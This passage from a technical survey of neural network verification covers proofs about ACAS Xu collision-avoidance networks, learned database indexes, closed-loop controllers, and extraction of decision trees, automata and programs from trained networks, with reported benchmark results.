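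The same procedure works for a table with five inputs. If the system uses the nearest entry, the table is constant within each cell, so the verifier only has to show that the network's scores stay within the tolerance of the stored scores, which is an ordinary query. Interpolation is harder to verify because the usual method in several dimensions multiplies inputs together, and many verifiers accept only linear conditions.

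Small cells are easy to verify because few neurons can switch inside them, but there are many of them. Verifying 120 million cells at a hundredth of a second each would take about two weeks on one machine, or a few hours on a hundred machines, which is reasonable for a function that thousands of aircraft might use.

Pilots and autopilots act on advice rather than scores, so a developer may prefer to prove a property of the advice. A practical requirement is that the network's advice always matches that of at least one surrounding table entry. Requiring it to match the nearest entry is less practical because the proof would fail wherever the network switches advisories slightly earlier or later than the table does. With five inputs, the surrounding entries are the 32 corners of a cell. If all 32 give "strong left", the network must give it throughout the cell, but if they differ, the network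 may give any advisory found at a corner.

A developer may not want the network to agree strictly with the table. Julian and colleagues show a simulated encounter in which the network alerts seven seconds earlier than the table and avoids a near collision. They think the smooth network fills the gaps between entries better than the nearest-entry rule does. Two hand-picked encounters can't establish this, and the averages hardly differ, but it is plausible because the jumps in the table come from how engineers stored it, not from the physics of flight. However, a developer who lets the network improve on the table no longer has a definition of the right answer, and must show in some other way that each departure is an improvement.

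### Rounding the inputs and checking every case

Jia and Rinard remove the gaps between entries. They put a rounding step q in front of the network f, so that the network only receives inputs from a fixed grid. The program then computes f(q(x)). There are infinitely many possible inputs x, but q(x) takes only finitely many values, so a developer can run the program on each value and check the result.

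The grid has 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four values for each of the two speeds, for a total of 860,672 points. Evaluating a network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons at every point took 0.384 seconds on one processor core. A network with seven layers of 100 neurons took 0.866 seconds. Once the outputs are available, any number of properties can be checked against them quickly. The rounding step slows the network down by about 2 percent.

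In a comparison on property 9, ReluVal, a verifier from 2018, took 0.6 seconds for the small network and 171 seconds for the large one, using several cores. Checking the 60 grid points inside the property's input set took 0.002 seconds for either network. The comparison is a little unfair because ReluVal solves a harder problem, covering the network without rounding and at every point between the grid points. But its running time grew because a verifier has to deal with the neurons, whose possible patterns multiply as the network grows. The time for enumeration depends only on the size of the grid and the time per evaluation. Enumeration also works for any architecture, including ones that no verifier supports.

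Unlike most proofs about neural networks, this method is exact, because it runs the program itself, rounding errors included, instead of modeling its arithmetic. This holds only if the program is deterministic and the developer tests the version that will run. Jia and Rinard evaluated their grid in large batches with PyTorch on a workstation. Since batch size can change the order of additions, a flight computer that handles one situation at a time might return slightly different scores. Running the enumeration on the target system or an accurate simulation of it, as they recommend, avoids the problem.

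The list of grid points needs care as well. A property's input set may contain inputs that round to a point outside it, and the check has to include those points. Property 9 allows directions down to −0.4 radians. The nearest direction on the grid is −0.471, which lies outside the permitted range. The 60 points that Jia and Rinard count are the ones inside the range, so by their own definition a full check of property 9 needs at least 30 more. This costs almost nothing to fix, since they had already evaluated the whole grid, but it is an easy mistake to make. (Their paper also gives the required advice as "strong left" in one place and "weak right" in another, which looks like a slip.)

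Rounding also lets a comparison at the table's entries cover every input. If the grid is the same as the table's, the rounded network and the nearest-entry table both depend only on q(x), so they agree at an input exactly when they agree at its grid point. In the two-entry example, the rounded program returns 0 for every negative x1 and 2 for every positive one, as the table does. Rounding doesn't make the network more accurate. Jia and Rinard's smaller network recommends the same advisory as their table at 96.87 percent of the entries, and the larger one at 98.54 percent. But the comparison gives a developer a complete list of the entries where each network disagrees with the table, about 27,000 for the smaller network and 12,600 for the larger.

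The network saves memory on the aircraft, which carries it instead of the table. The check requires the whole table, but it runs on the ground, on a computer with plenty of memory.

However, the program loses the smooth behaviour between entries that Julian and colleagues valued, and its advice can flip when an input crosses the midpoint between two grid values. Jia and Rinard reply that the nearest-entry rule already gave acceptable results in simulation, and that a developer can use a finer grid than the table's if the network interpolates well. They could not test the original 45 networks this way because the training data and source code were unavailable to them for regulatory reasons. Instead, they trained their own networks on a table from a related open-source system, whose ranges fit property 9 better than the other properties.

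The number of inputs is a more basic limit, because each input multiplies the size of the grid. Checking all 120 million entries of the ACAS Xu table would take about a minute at the speed of the smaller network. Ten inputs with 20 values each give about 10^13 combinations, which would take nearly two months. Rounding related inputs together can reduce the number somewhat, since some combinations never occur, but the method is still infeasible for images or text.

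### Keeping part of the table

Networks can still be used when a comparison with the lookup table finds thousands of exceptions. In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid design for ACAS Xu that keeps the table entries wherever nobody has proved that the networks agree with them and uses the networks everywhere else.

Before deployment, the developer divides the inputs into boxes. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that the network's advice is acceptable according to the table. The developer deletes the box's table entries if the proof succeeds and keeps them if the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time. In flight, the program checks which box the current input falls into, then uses the network if that box was verified and the stored entries if it wasn't.

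In the two-entry example, the difference between the network and the straight line is 1 − |x1|, so with a tolerance of 0.5 the proof succeeds for x1 from −1 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. It fails between −0.5 and 0.5, where the program still uses x1 + 1 from the table. The combined program is therefore within 0.5 of the table everywhere, even though the network alone is not.

A failed proof matters less in the hybrid design. For a network on its own, one counterexample disproves the claim of agreement, and an undecided box leaves it unproven. In the hybrid design, either result only means using some memory to store table entries. The verifier doesn't have to be complete, because failing to prove a true property just adds a few stored entries. It does have to be sound, because a false proof would cause the system to delete entries it needs.

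If the table takes 2.4 gigabytes, the memory limit of 120 megabytes is 5 percent of its size. The networks take 2.4 megabytes, and marking each of the 120 million entries as kept or deleted takes another 15, which leaves room to keep about 4 percent of the entries. The large network disagreed with the table at 2 percent of the entries, which would fit. But the verifier will also fail in some boxes where the network is right at the entries but wrong between them, or right everywhere but hard to analyse. Whether the total stays below 4 percent depends on the networks, the boxes and the tolerance. With rounded inputs, only the entries where the network disagrees with the table would have to stay, so at 2 percent the design would fit and would give the table's advice for every input.

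In the hybrid, the code that chooses between network and table must also be correct, and the advice may change abruptly at the edge of a box. The hybrid can't be better than the table by more than the tolerance allows, so any faults in the table remain. Even perfect agreement with the table wouldn't show that the aircraft stay apart, because that depends on how they move and respond over time.

### Learned database indexes

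Databases also use lookup structures, and for them a bound on the network's error is useful in itself. A database that stores records in sorted order needs an index to find the position of a key, such as a customer number. A learned index is a network that predicts the position from the key. The prediction is usually slightly off, so the database then searches nearby.

How far the database has to search depends on the largest possible error in the network's prediction of a record's position. Suppose a table has a million records and a proof shows that the prediction is never off by more than 100 positions. The database then has to search only 201 positions, which takes about 8 steps if it halves the range each time, compared with 20 for the whole table. Without a proved bound, a record that the search doesn't find might be missing from the table or just outside the range searched.

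A developer can run the network on every key already in the database and record the largest error, just as for the entries of the ACAS Xu table. Bounding the error for values between those keys requires a proof. People may look up a customer number that doesn't exist, or ask for all records above a value that isn't a key, and the database has to find the right place for those too.

The competition's NN4Sys benchmark contains properties of this kind. Each one lists input intervals and the interval in which the network's output must lie. Only two of the benchmark's eleven networks are learned indexes. Four estimate how many records a query will return, and five choose the quality of a video stream. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances, and no tool found a counterexample. Vibecheck proved 184 and PyRAT 163. SuperSimple proved only 26, so simple bounds are still not enough for most of the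 set.

A typical learned index is a tree of small networks, in which the first network's prediction determines which one runs next. Most verifiers don't support this kind of switch, so the benchmark uses a single larger network instead. The proofs apply only to that network, and a database that uses the original tree would need separate proofs.

A successful proof can also do more for a database than for an aircraft, because the database can compare the key it found with the requested key when the search ends. A wrong prediction therefore slows the search but need not produce a wrong answer. An aircraft has no such check on bad advice when it has to turn.

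## From the network to the system it steers

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single run of a network. In flight, the system runs a network every second, and each turn it advises changes where the aircraft are at the next run. The advice also helps determine which of the 45 networks runs next. A series of decisions that each look reasonable can therefore end in a collision.

### The closed loop

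A network and the physical system it steers form a closed loop. The state x contains everything about the physical system that matters for its future, such as positions and speeds. The network f receives the state and computes a command. The dynamics g, which are the system's laws of motion, determine the next state from the current state and the command:

next x = g(x, f(x)).

The network then receives the new state, and the cycle repeats.

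Suppose the example network controls a water tank. Let x be the water level in metres above a target, and set x1 = x and x2 = 0, so that the output is y = 2·ReLU(x). Every minute, the inflow raises the level by 0.2 and a drain lowers it by y/4:

next x = x + 0.2 − y/4.

The level starts between −1 and 1 and has to stay between −1.5 and 1.5, which it does.

A drain six times as wide would lower the level by 1.5·y. At x = 1 the network would still output 2, but the level would drop to −1.8. The network satisfies Property A, that y never exceeds 2.5, in both tanks, but only the first tank is safe. A proof about the network alone can't establish that a tank is safe, because it leaves out the tank's dynamics.

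### Following the system forward

The most common way to analyse a closed loop is forward reachability:

1. Take a set that contains every possible starting state.
2. Bound the network's output over this set, as a verifier does for a single pass.
3. Apply the dynamics to get a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check that the new set contains no unsafe state, then return to step 2.

If every set up to some time limit avoids the unsafe states, the system is safe until then.

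Simple intervals give bounds on the original tank's level at each step. x starts between −1 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2 and the drain lowers the level by 0 to 0.5. The next level is therefore at least −1 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −1.3 and at most 1 + 0.2 − 0 = 1.2. In the second step y can be up to 2.4, so the drain lowers the level by up to 0.6, and the bounds become −1.7 and 1.4.

| Step | True range of x | Range from intervals |
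|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | −0.8 to 0.7 | −1.3 to 1.2 |
| 2 | −0.6 to 0.55 | −1.7 to 1.4 |

The computed range grows even though the true range shrinks. After two steps the computed range includes levels below −1.5, so the analysis can't rule out a violation, although none occurs. The interval calculation combines the lowest level with the widest drain opening, even though the drain opens only when the level is high. The second step starts from the first step's inflated range, so the errors compound.

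Linear bounds on y in terms of x give the exact ranges here. With more state variables, the shape of the enclosing sets also adds error. Suppose a two-dimensional state rotates by 45 degrees at each step, and the analysis encloses every set in an upright square. Each new square has to be √2 times as wide as the last, so after ten steps it is 32 times as wide as the true set, which has rotated but not grown. Tools therefore use more flexible shapes, such as those described by polynomials with an error term, and split the starting set into smaller pieces.

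### The 2026 competition for neural controllers

The ARCH competition tests tools on closed loops of this kind every year without ranking them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks, including a cruise control, a quadrotor and a spacecraft docking manoeuvre. Some benchmarks have several instances, making 23 in total, and not every tool attempted all 23.

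| Tool | Verified | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

(One of immrax's two violations is uncertain, because the text of the report calls the same result a proof.)

Together the tools settled 21 of the 23 instances, all except the docking manoeuvre and a pole balanced on a moving cart. CORA's count includes a proof for the pole, but it covers only about 2.6 percent of the starting set, because each starting range was cut to 40 percent of its width. The pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the errors can build up over 500 steps in a ten-second run.

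The docking benchmark lasts 40 seconds. CORA's simulations looked stable, but the set of reachable states it computed grew too large to prove anything. JuliaReach completed a proof with the range of starting speeds halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety requirement, a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft.

Results also varied widely on the instances the tools settled. CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, while JuliaReach succeeded only when each of six starting ranges was reduced to a hundredth of its width. Training made a large difference on a navigation task, where CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify one whose training used whole sets of inputs.

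These problems are small. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and no benchmark covers more than 40 seconds. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) tested the same four tools and a fifth, NNV, on the same benchmarks. Progress since then was mostly in speed. The four tools settled essentially the same instances in 2026, but JuliaReach cut its time on one double-pendulum instance from 40 minutes to 14.

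### Working back from a collision

An analysis can also start from the unsafe states and work backward to the states that could lead to them. In the tank with the wide drain, a positive level x becomes 0.2 − 2x, which is below −1.5 whenever x is above 0.85. Some permitted starting levels are above 0.85, so the tank is unsafe.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, applied this idea to the 45 prototype networks. They made assumptions that favour the system:

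- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The aircraft itself also keeps a constant speed and follows every advisory exactly and immediately.
- The sensors have no errors.

An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart. It ends in a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. The analysis checks for this once a second.

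The method rounds positions, speeds and headings before they reach the network, much as Jia and Rinard round the network's inputs. At the first setting, with positions rounded to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, the collision states fall into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, the program

1. assumes that a particular advisory was in force and calculates where the aircraft were one second earlier,
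2. runs the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states,
3. keeps only the states in which a network would really have given that advisory, and
4. repeats the process from the states that remain.

If no states remain, that group of collisions can't occur. If the program gets back to a valid starting state, it has found a path to a collision in the rounded system. Bak and Tran then replayed the path on the original networks without rounding. If the collision disappeared, they repeated the analysis with finer rounding. The backward calculation is exact for the rounded system because an aircraft's motion during a fixed turn is linear in the variables Bak and Tran chose. The calculation also needs no bounds on the networks' outputs, since it only runs the networks.

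The search usually found a collision within a minute when the original networks were steering. In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, and a property of a single output could require nothing more, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might prevent the collision.

In another, more worrying case, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back, causing the collision. In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the input for the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump causes the switch.

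Verifiers have proved most of the ten properties on these networks. The proofs are consistent with the collisions because none of the ten properties requires the aircraft to stay apart.

Random simulation would have found some of these cases but not others. Under the same assumptions, 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude produced about 17 collisions on average. When the vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so most runs of 1.5 million would have produced none.

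The method also proved that the rounded system never allows a collision when the aircraft's own speed is limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. It doesn't extend to the original networks, which receive inputs without rounding. Those networks allowed a collision at 964 feet per second.

The networks were an early research prototype by Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and their co-workers. ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration develops, and it takes its scores from the table. Bak and Tran didn't test the table or the later networks that matched its collision rate in simulation, so their result doesn't show that an aircraft equipped with ACAS Xu would have these collisions.

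### Guarantees without a time limit

A cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is. An invariant can prove this, whereas forward reachability up to a time limit can't. An invariant is a set of states that contains every starting state, contains no unsafe state, and can't be left in one step. In the original tank, any level between −1 and 1 leads to a level between −0.8 and 0.7 at the next step. The range from −1 to 1 is therefore an invariant, so checking one step proves that the level stays safe forever.

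A Lyapunov function that falls at every step until the system reaches its resting point can show in addition that the system settles down. The tank's resting point is 0.4, where inflow and drainage balance, so let

V(x) = |x − 0.4|.

Each step halves V if x is positive or zero, and reduces V by 0.2 if x is negative. The level therefore approaches 0.4 from every starting point.

A verifier for single networks can check such claims. V equals ReLU(x − 0.4) + ReLU(0.4 − x), so a developer can combine the controller, the dynamics and V into one larger ReLU network whose output is the change in V. The verifier then checks whether any state makes this output zero or positive. The check has to exclude the resting point, where V is already zero and can't fall.

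The LSNC-ReLU benchmark in the 2026 verification competition does roughly this for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. Each of its 80 instances covers a randomly chosen ring of states in which V lies between two given values, according to Ladner and colleagues. If the condition fails in a ring, the proposed function V doesn't prove stability there, but the quadrotor could still be stable, since another function might work. Proofs for separate rings add up to a stability proof for the whole region only if the rings cover it without gaps.

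Another benchmark, cersyve, has 12 instances about invariants. Each network contains a controller, the dynamics and a learned function that marks out a supposedly safe set. The verifier has to show that every state in this set meets the safety constraints and that the system never leaves the set. The instances cover the entire bounded state space, which has two to six variables, rather than a small neighbourhood of one input as in most robustness benchmarks.

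### An envelope of safe actions

Finding the invariant is often the difficult part of such a proof. Control engineers have already worked out invariants for many systems, and *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reuses this work. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state without choosing one.

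Consider a car that follows another at distance p and closes in at speed v. It can brake at a rate of up to B and makes a new decision every T seconds. Braking takes a distance of v²/(2B), so a simplified envelope would allow the car to coast until its next decision only if

p − vT > v²/(2B).

With v = 10 metres per second, B = 5 and T = 0.1, the car may coast if the gap is more than 11 metres and must brake otherwise. Within these limits, a network can learn a comfortable or economical way of driving.

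The proof has three parts. The first shows that every controller that obeys the envelope is safe for unlimited time. It uses differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for programs that mix decisions with continuous motion. This logic can express the claim that the cars never touch, however many rounds of deciding and driving take place. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof. Because differential equations describe the motion, the guarantee covers every moment, including those between decisions.

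Next, a procedure called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the action. Finally, a verifier checks whether the network's action satisfies this formula in every state of the invariant. Teuber and colleagues prove that if this check succeeds, the safety guarantee also holds for the system when the network controls it.

Daggitt and colleagues divide their proof about a car in a crosswind in much the same way, but their tool accepts only linear conditions, and the v² above isn't linear. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a tool that bounds such curves above and below with straight pieces and passes the resulting linear queries to the verifier nnenum. Each apparent counterexample lies in a region where the network is linear, so a second solver can check the exact formula there without encoding the whole network. The tool took 47 to 300 seconds, depending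 on the network and the approximation, to verify a cruise control or list all its counterexample regions.

Their main test was a set of networks that give pilots vertical advice, such as "do not climb". Each has 270 ReLUs, and the previous advisory determines which network runs. For an intruder in level flight, they proved that two of the eight networks they analysed are safe, the ones that run after "do not climb" and "do not descend". Each proof took about 20 minutes. The proofs leave out "clear of conflict" advice and assume that the encounter starts inside the invariant.

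The other six networks were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. In one example, a network switches its advice to the pilot from climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more to descending at the same rate, and a near collision follows six seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two networks that were safe in level flight.

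Good average performance was also misleading in a simulated airship. The researchers trained a controller that did very well in ordinary tests, but the analysis showed that unlikely gusts of wind made it unsafe across large parts of its input space. They say the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of neural controllers that are safe for unlimited time.

### The model of the physical system

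All these methods take a model of the system's dynamics as given. If the real system moves differently, the theorem is still true of the model but may not apply to the real system.

A change in timing can reverse a verification result. In the 2026 ARCH competition, three tools verified a pendulum controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, treated the same network as reacting continuously and found a violation. Assumptions about human behavior can also change the result. In one aircraft encounter, with the aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, the system avoids a collision if the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, but the aircraft come too close if the pilot always picks the worst one.

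The model of the system can itself be a network. In LSNC-ReLU, the dynamics come from a small ReLU network trained to imitate a quadrotor, so ordinary verifiers can handle the whole query. The proofs apply to the model, and extending them to a real quadrotor would require a bound on the difference between the two.

Suppose the inflow to the tank is really 0.8 per minute instead of 0.2. The network is unchanged, but the level rises from 1 to 1.3, then 1.45, then 1.525, which is above the limit. A faulty sensor could have a similar effect if it reads too low, because the drain would not open far enough.

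The usual remedy is to prove safety for a range of dynamics and sensor errors instead of a single model. The competition's unicycle benchmark, for example, includes an unknown acceleration error of at most 0.0001. The tank tolerates much more uncertainty. For any inflow between 0 and 0.5, even one that changes from minute to minute, a level between −1 and 1 is followed by another in that range. Someone still has to measure whether the real inflow stays between 0 and 0.5.

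## Extracting a symbolic program and proving it correct

Developers can derive a readable program from a trained network and prove properties of the program, which is often much easier than verifying the network directly. Researchers call this symbolic extraction. How far the proof applies to the finished product depends on how closely the program matches the network and on which of the two the product runs.

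### An exact formula for the example network

The example network is small enough to extract by hand. Each ReLU returns the larger of zero and its input, so y = max(0, a) + max(0, b). The sum of two maxima is the largest sum that takes one item from each, which gives max(0, a, b, a + b). Since a + b = 2·x1,

y = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1).

This formula equals the network's output at every input. On the square, the four items reach at most 0, 2, 2 and 2. The maximum of y there is therefore 2, which proves property A (y never exceeds 2.5) without any search.

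Larger networks rarely give such a convenient formula. If the second output weight were −1, y would be a difference of two maxima, and we couldn't read off its largest value in the same way. An exact formula can also be much longer than the network, because the list of items can double with every neuron. A sum of 20 ReLUs can have about a million items.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, give a general version that writes a trained network as a list of regions, each with a linear formula (plus a constant) that matches the network exactly there. To keep the list manageable, they take two-dimensional slices of the input space. An example network with three inputs and four hidden neurons has six regions on a square slice. For an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, they drew exact maps of the advice within seconds. One map shows a band of positions, behind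 the aircraft and to its left, where an intruder triggers the advice "weak left", which turns the aircraft towards the intruder.

### Replacement, equivalence and fidelity

Most extraction methods produce a program that is simpler than the network and doesn't match it everywhere. Suppose that a system raises an alarm when the example network's output exceeds 1.5, and that someone extracts this rule:

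raise an alarm if x1 is greater than 0.75.

The rule makes the same decision as the network on 63/64 of the square, or 98.4 percent. The exceptions form two small triangles. At (0.7, 0.9), for example, y is 1.6, so the network raises an alarm and the rule doesn't. A test on 100 random inputs would miss both triangles about one time in five.

Now take the claim that there is never an alarm when x1 is at most 0.7. It is true of the rule and false of the network. Three different guarantees are easy to confuse here:

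- Replacement. The developer proves the claim for the rule, installs the rule and discards the network. The proof covers the product, although the product no longer raises alarms in the two triangles, which may or may not be acceptable.
- Equivalence. Somebody proves that the program and the network agree on every input. Every property of the program then holds for the network too. The formula with four items has this guarantee, but the alarm rule can't have it.
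- Fidelity. The program agrees with the network on a large share of sampled inputs. If the network stays in the product, a proof about the program doesn't carry over to it, even at 98.4 percent.

### Decision trees from control policies

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, aim for replacement. Their method, VIPER, turns a network that controls a game or a machine into a decision tree. At each node the tree compares one input with a constant, and at the end of each path it gives an action. VIPER works as follows:

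1. Run the current controller, which is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that, and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to the earlier ones and resample them, so that states where a wrong action costs most appear most often.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample and return to step 1. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best.

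Running the tree matters because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never reach. The weights in step 3 come from the network's estimates of future reward. In Pong, a wrong move makes almost no difference when the ball is far away, but one made just before the ball reaches the paddle can lose the game.

Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why matching the best controller's actions as often as possible is a poor goal. The example amounts to a corridor in which the best controller walks left and, one room before the end, steps down to collect a reward. A controller that always walks left matches it in every room but one and earns nothing, while one that always walks right differs from it almost everywhere but finds a reward nearly as large at the other end.

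On the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes with a perfect score. An older method that weights all states equally needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. It took under three seconds to compute how far one game state can change before the tree's action changes. For a network trained on the same kind of input, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Verifiers have become much faster since 2018, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

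The researchers had no model of how Atari Pong moves, so they couldn't prove that the tree always wins. They built a simplified version in which the ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. A tree with 31 nodes played it perfectly in 50 test games. The logic solver Z3 then found a losing game, in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle oscillates and misses it. Adding one node at the top of the tree fixed this, and so did making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that a ball starting in the upper half always gets back there within 40 steps. The same argument then applies from there, so the tree never loses.

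The original network didn't lose that game, so the extraction had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues add that they can't tell whether the network loses other games. Only the repaired tree has been proved correct, which is a good reason to use it instead of the network.

Their other results show some limits. A three-node tree balanced a pole on a moving cart, but the proof covers only ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the motion. For a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

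*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several controllers that act at once, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that smaller trees can perform as well as VIPER's. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't follow a deep tree's calculation, even though they can look up the rule behind any single action. This makes the controller hard to understand, but a solver can still verify it.

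### Automata from recurrent networks

A finite automaton is a natural program to extract from a recurrent network that only has to accept or reject sequences of symbols. An automaton has a fixed number of states, a rule for moving between them as it reads each symbol, and a list of the states in which it accepts.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, a learning algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* needs a teacher that can answer whether a given string belongs to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. Running the network on the string answers the first question. The second is probably intractable, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer.

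They divide the network's possible internal states into regions and treat each region as one state of a second automaton. They then search for a string that this automaton and the one from L* classify differently, and run the network on it. If the L* automaton is wrong, L* uses the string as a counterexample to build a better automaton. Otherwise, they divide one of the regions further. The process stops when the two automata agree or time runs out.

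Weiss and colleagues point out that agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network. The second automaton follows just one sample state from each region, and other states in that region may behave differently. In one of their experiments, the process stopped with a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

Testing more strings doesn't solve the problem. For example, a recurrent network might have a state h that starts at 0 and grows by 0.001 with every symbol, and accept a string unless h exceeds 1. An automaton that accepts everything agrees with this network on every string of up to 1,000 symbols and is wrong about all longer ones. With a two-symbol alphabet, testing every string of up to 30 symbols would take more than two billion tests and find no difference.

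One could prove equivalence by showing that each symbol moves every internal state in a region to the region the automaton specifies, and that all states in a region give the same verdict. Each claim concerns a single step, so a verifier could check it. Weiss and colleagues leave such a guarantee to future work.

The method is good at finding faults. One network had correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings as email addresses or not. Within seconds, the extraction found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". Random sampling found no new error in 400 seconds.

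The method also did well when the network had learned a simple language. It recovered the right automaton for seven standard test languages in under two seconds each, and for 36 of 54 randomly generated ones. It did worse when no small automaton existed. For strings with balanced brackets, L* learned one more level of nesting from each new counterexample. This could have continued forever, because a finite automaton can't handle unlimited nesting.

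### Binary networks as decision diagrams

Equivalence is possible when every input and every neuron's output is 0 or 1. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when

1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52.

The neuron has only eight possible inputs. Checking them all shows that it needs A or B to fire when C is 0, and both when C is 1. This logical rule matches the neuron on every input, so it can replace the weights without changing the neuron's output.

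Shi and colleagues convert each neuron into a decision diagram, connect the diagrams the way the neurons are connected, and convert the result into a sentential decision diagram. A computer can then count the inputs that produce a given output in time proportional to the size of this diagram.

They tried this on a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in 16 × 16 black-and-white images with 98.74 percent accuracy. The diagram had 5,900 nodes and covered all 2^256 possible images. It showed that for one picture of a zero, three white pixels guarantee the classification "zero", whatever values the other 253 pixels take. The researchers painted a one around those three pixels, and the network still classified the image as a zero.

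For two networks that distinguish ones from twos, they calculated how many pixels someone has to flip to change the answer. The average over every possible image was 11.77 for one network and 3.62 for the other, although their test accuracies differed by only 1.25 percentage points. Most possible images look like random noise, however, and on the actual test images the averages were much closer, at 4.47 and 2.61.

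The equivalence holds for the network with 0-or-1 neurons. Shi and colleagues trained it with smooth activation functions and then replaced these with step functions, so the diagram doesn't describe the network as it was during training.

The main obstacle is the size of the diagram. In the worst case, a neuron with n inputs needs a diagram of about 2^(n/2) nodes, or 2^128 for a 256-pixel image. In a test with single neurons of this size, diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits in the weights, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. Two digits were enough for 98.6 percent accuracy, so a developer can round the weights to keep the diagram small, as long as the product also uses the rounded weights. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) also addresses turning a neuron into a diagram.

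### Reading the algorithm from a network's internal states

The extraction methods for trees and automata rely mostly on observing a network's behavior. Mechanistic interpretability instead tries to find out how the network produces that behavior by studying its weights and internal values. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated this for small recurrent networks in *Opening the AI black box*. Their system, MIPS, turns a network into a Python program.

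MIPS first searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler form that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged. If the network's internal states form 2^b tight clusters, MIPS treats each state as b bits, and if they lie on a regular grid, it treats them as whole numbers. This turns the network into lookup tables, and MIPS finally searches for and finds short formulas that reproduce them.

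The internal states of a network that adds two binary numbers formed four clusters, which MIPS interpreted as two bits. The resulting program uses the ordinary method of adding with a carry, reading one digit of each number at a time, starting with the lowest. The output digit is 1 if an odd number of the two input digits and the carry are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are.

The program is easy to prove correct. In each of the eight possible cases, the two digits and the old carry add up to the output digit plus twice the new carry. So if the program is right for the digits so far, it is also right after the next one, and by induction it is right for numbers of any length. Michaud and colleagues carried out such a proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, but had to write it by hand. The proof covers only the Python program, so it doesn't show that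 the recurrent network can add numbers longer than the ones in its tests.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which saw examples of each task and wrote code directly, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. GPT-4 Turbo belonged to OpenAI's latest generation of models in January 2024, so the comparison is of little use for judging current ones. Michaud and colleagues had left out every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, but MIPS still failed to extract a program for some simple tasks, such as finding the largest number so far. In some failures, noise had put a few wrong entries into the lookup tables. In others, the network stored information as continuous quantities, which MIPS can't represent.

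In 2026, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* applied the idea to a language model of GPT-2's size, but covered only one small circuit and a fixed set of prompts.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

An explanation of how a network works can also be useful when the network itself is deployed. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such explanations to shorten proofs about the network.

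Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. On average, the models answered correctly on 99.92 percent of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. They wanted to prove a lower bound on this accuracy with less computation than running every sequence takes.

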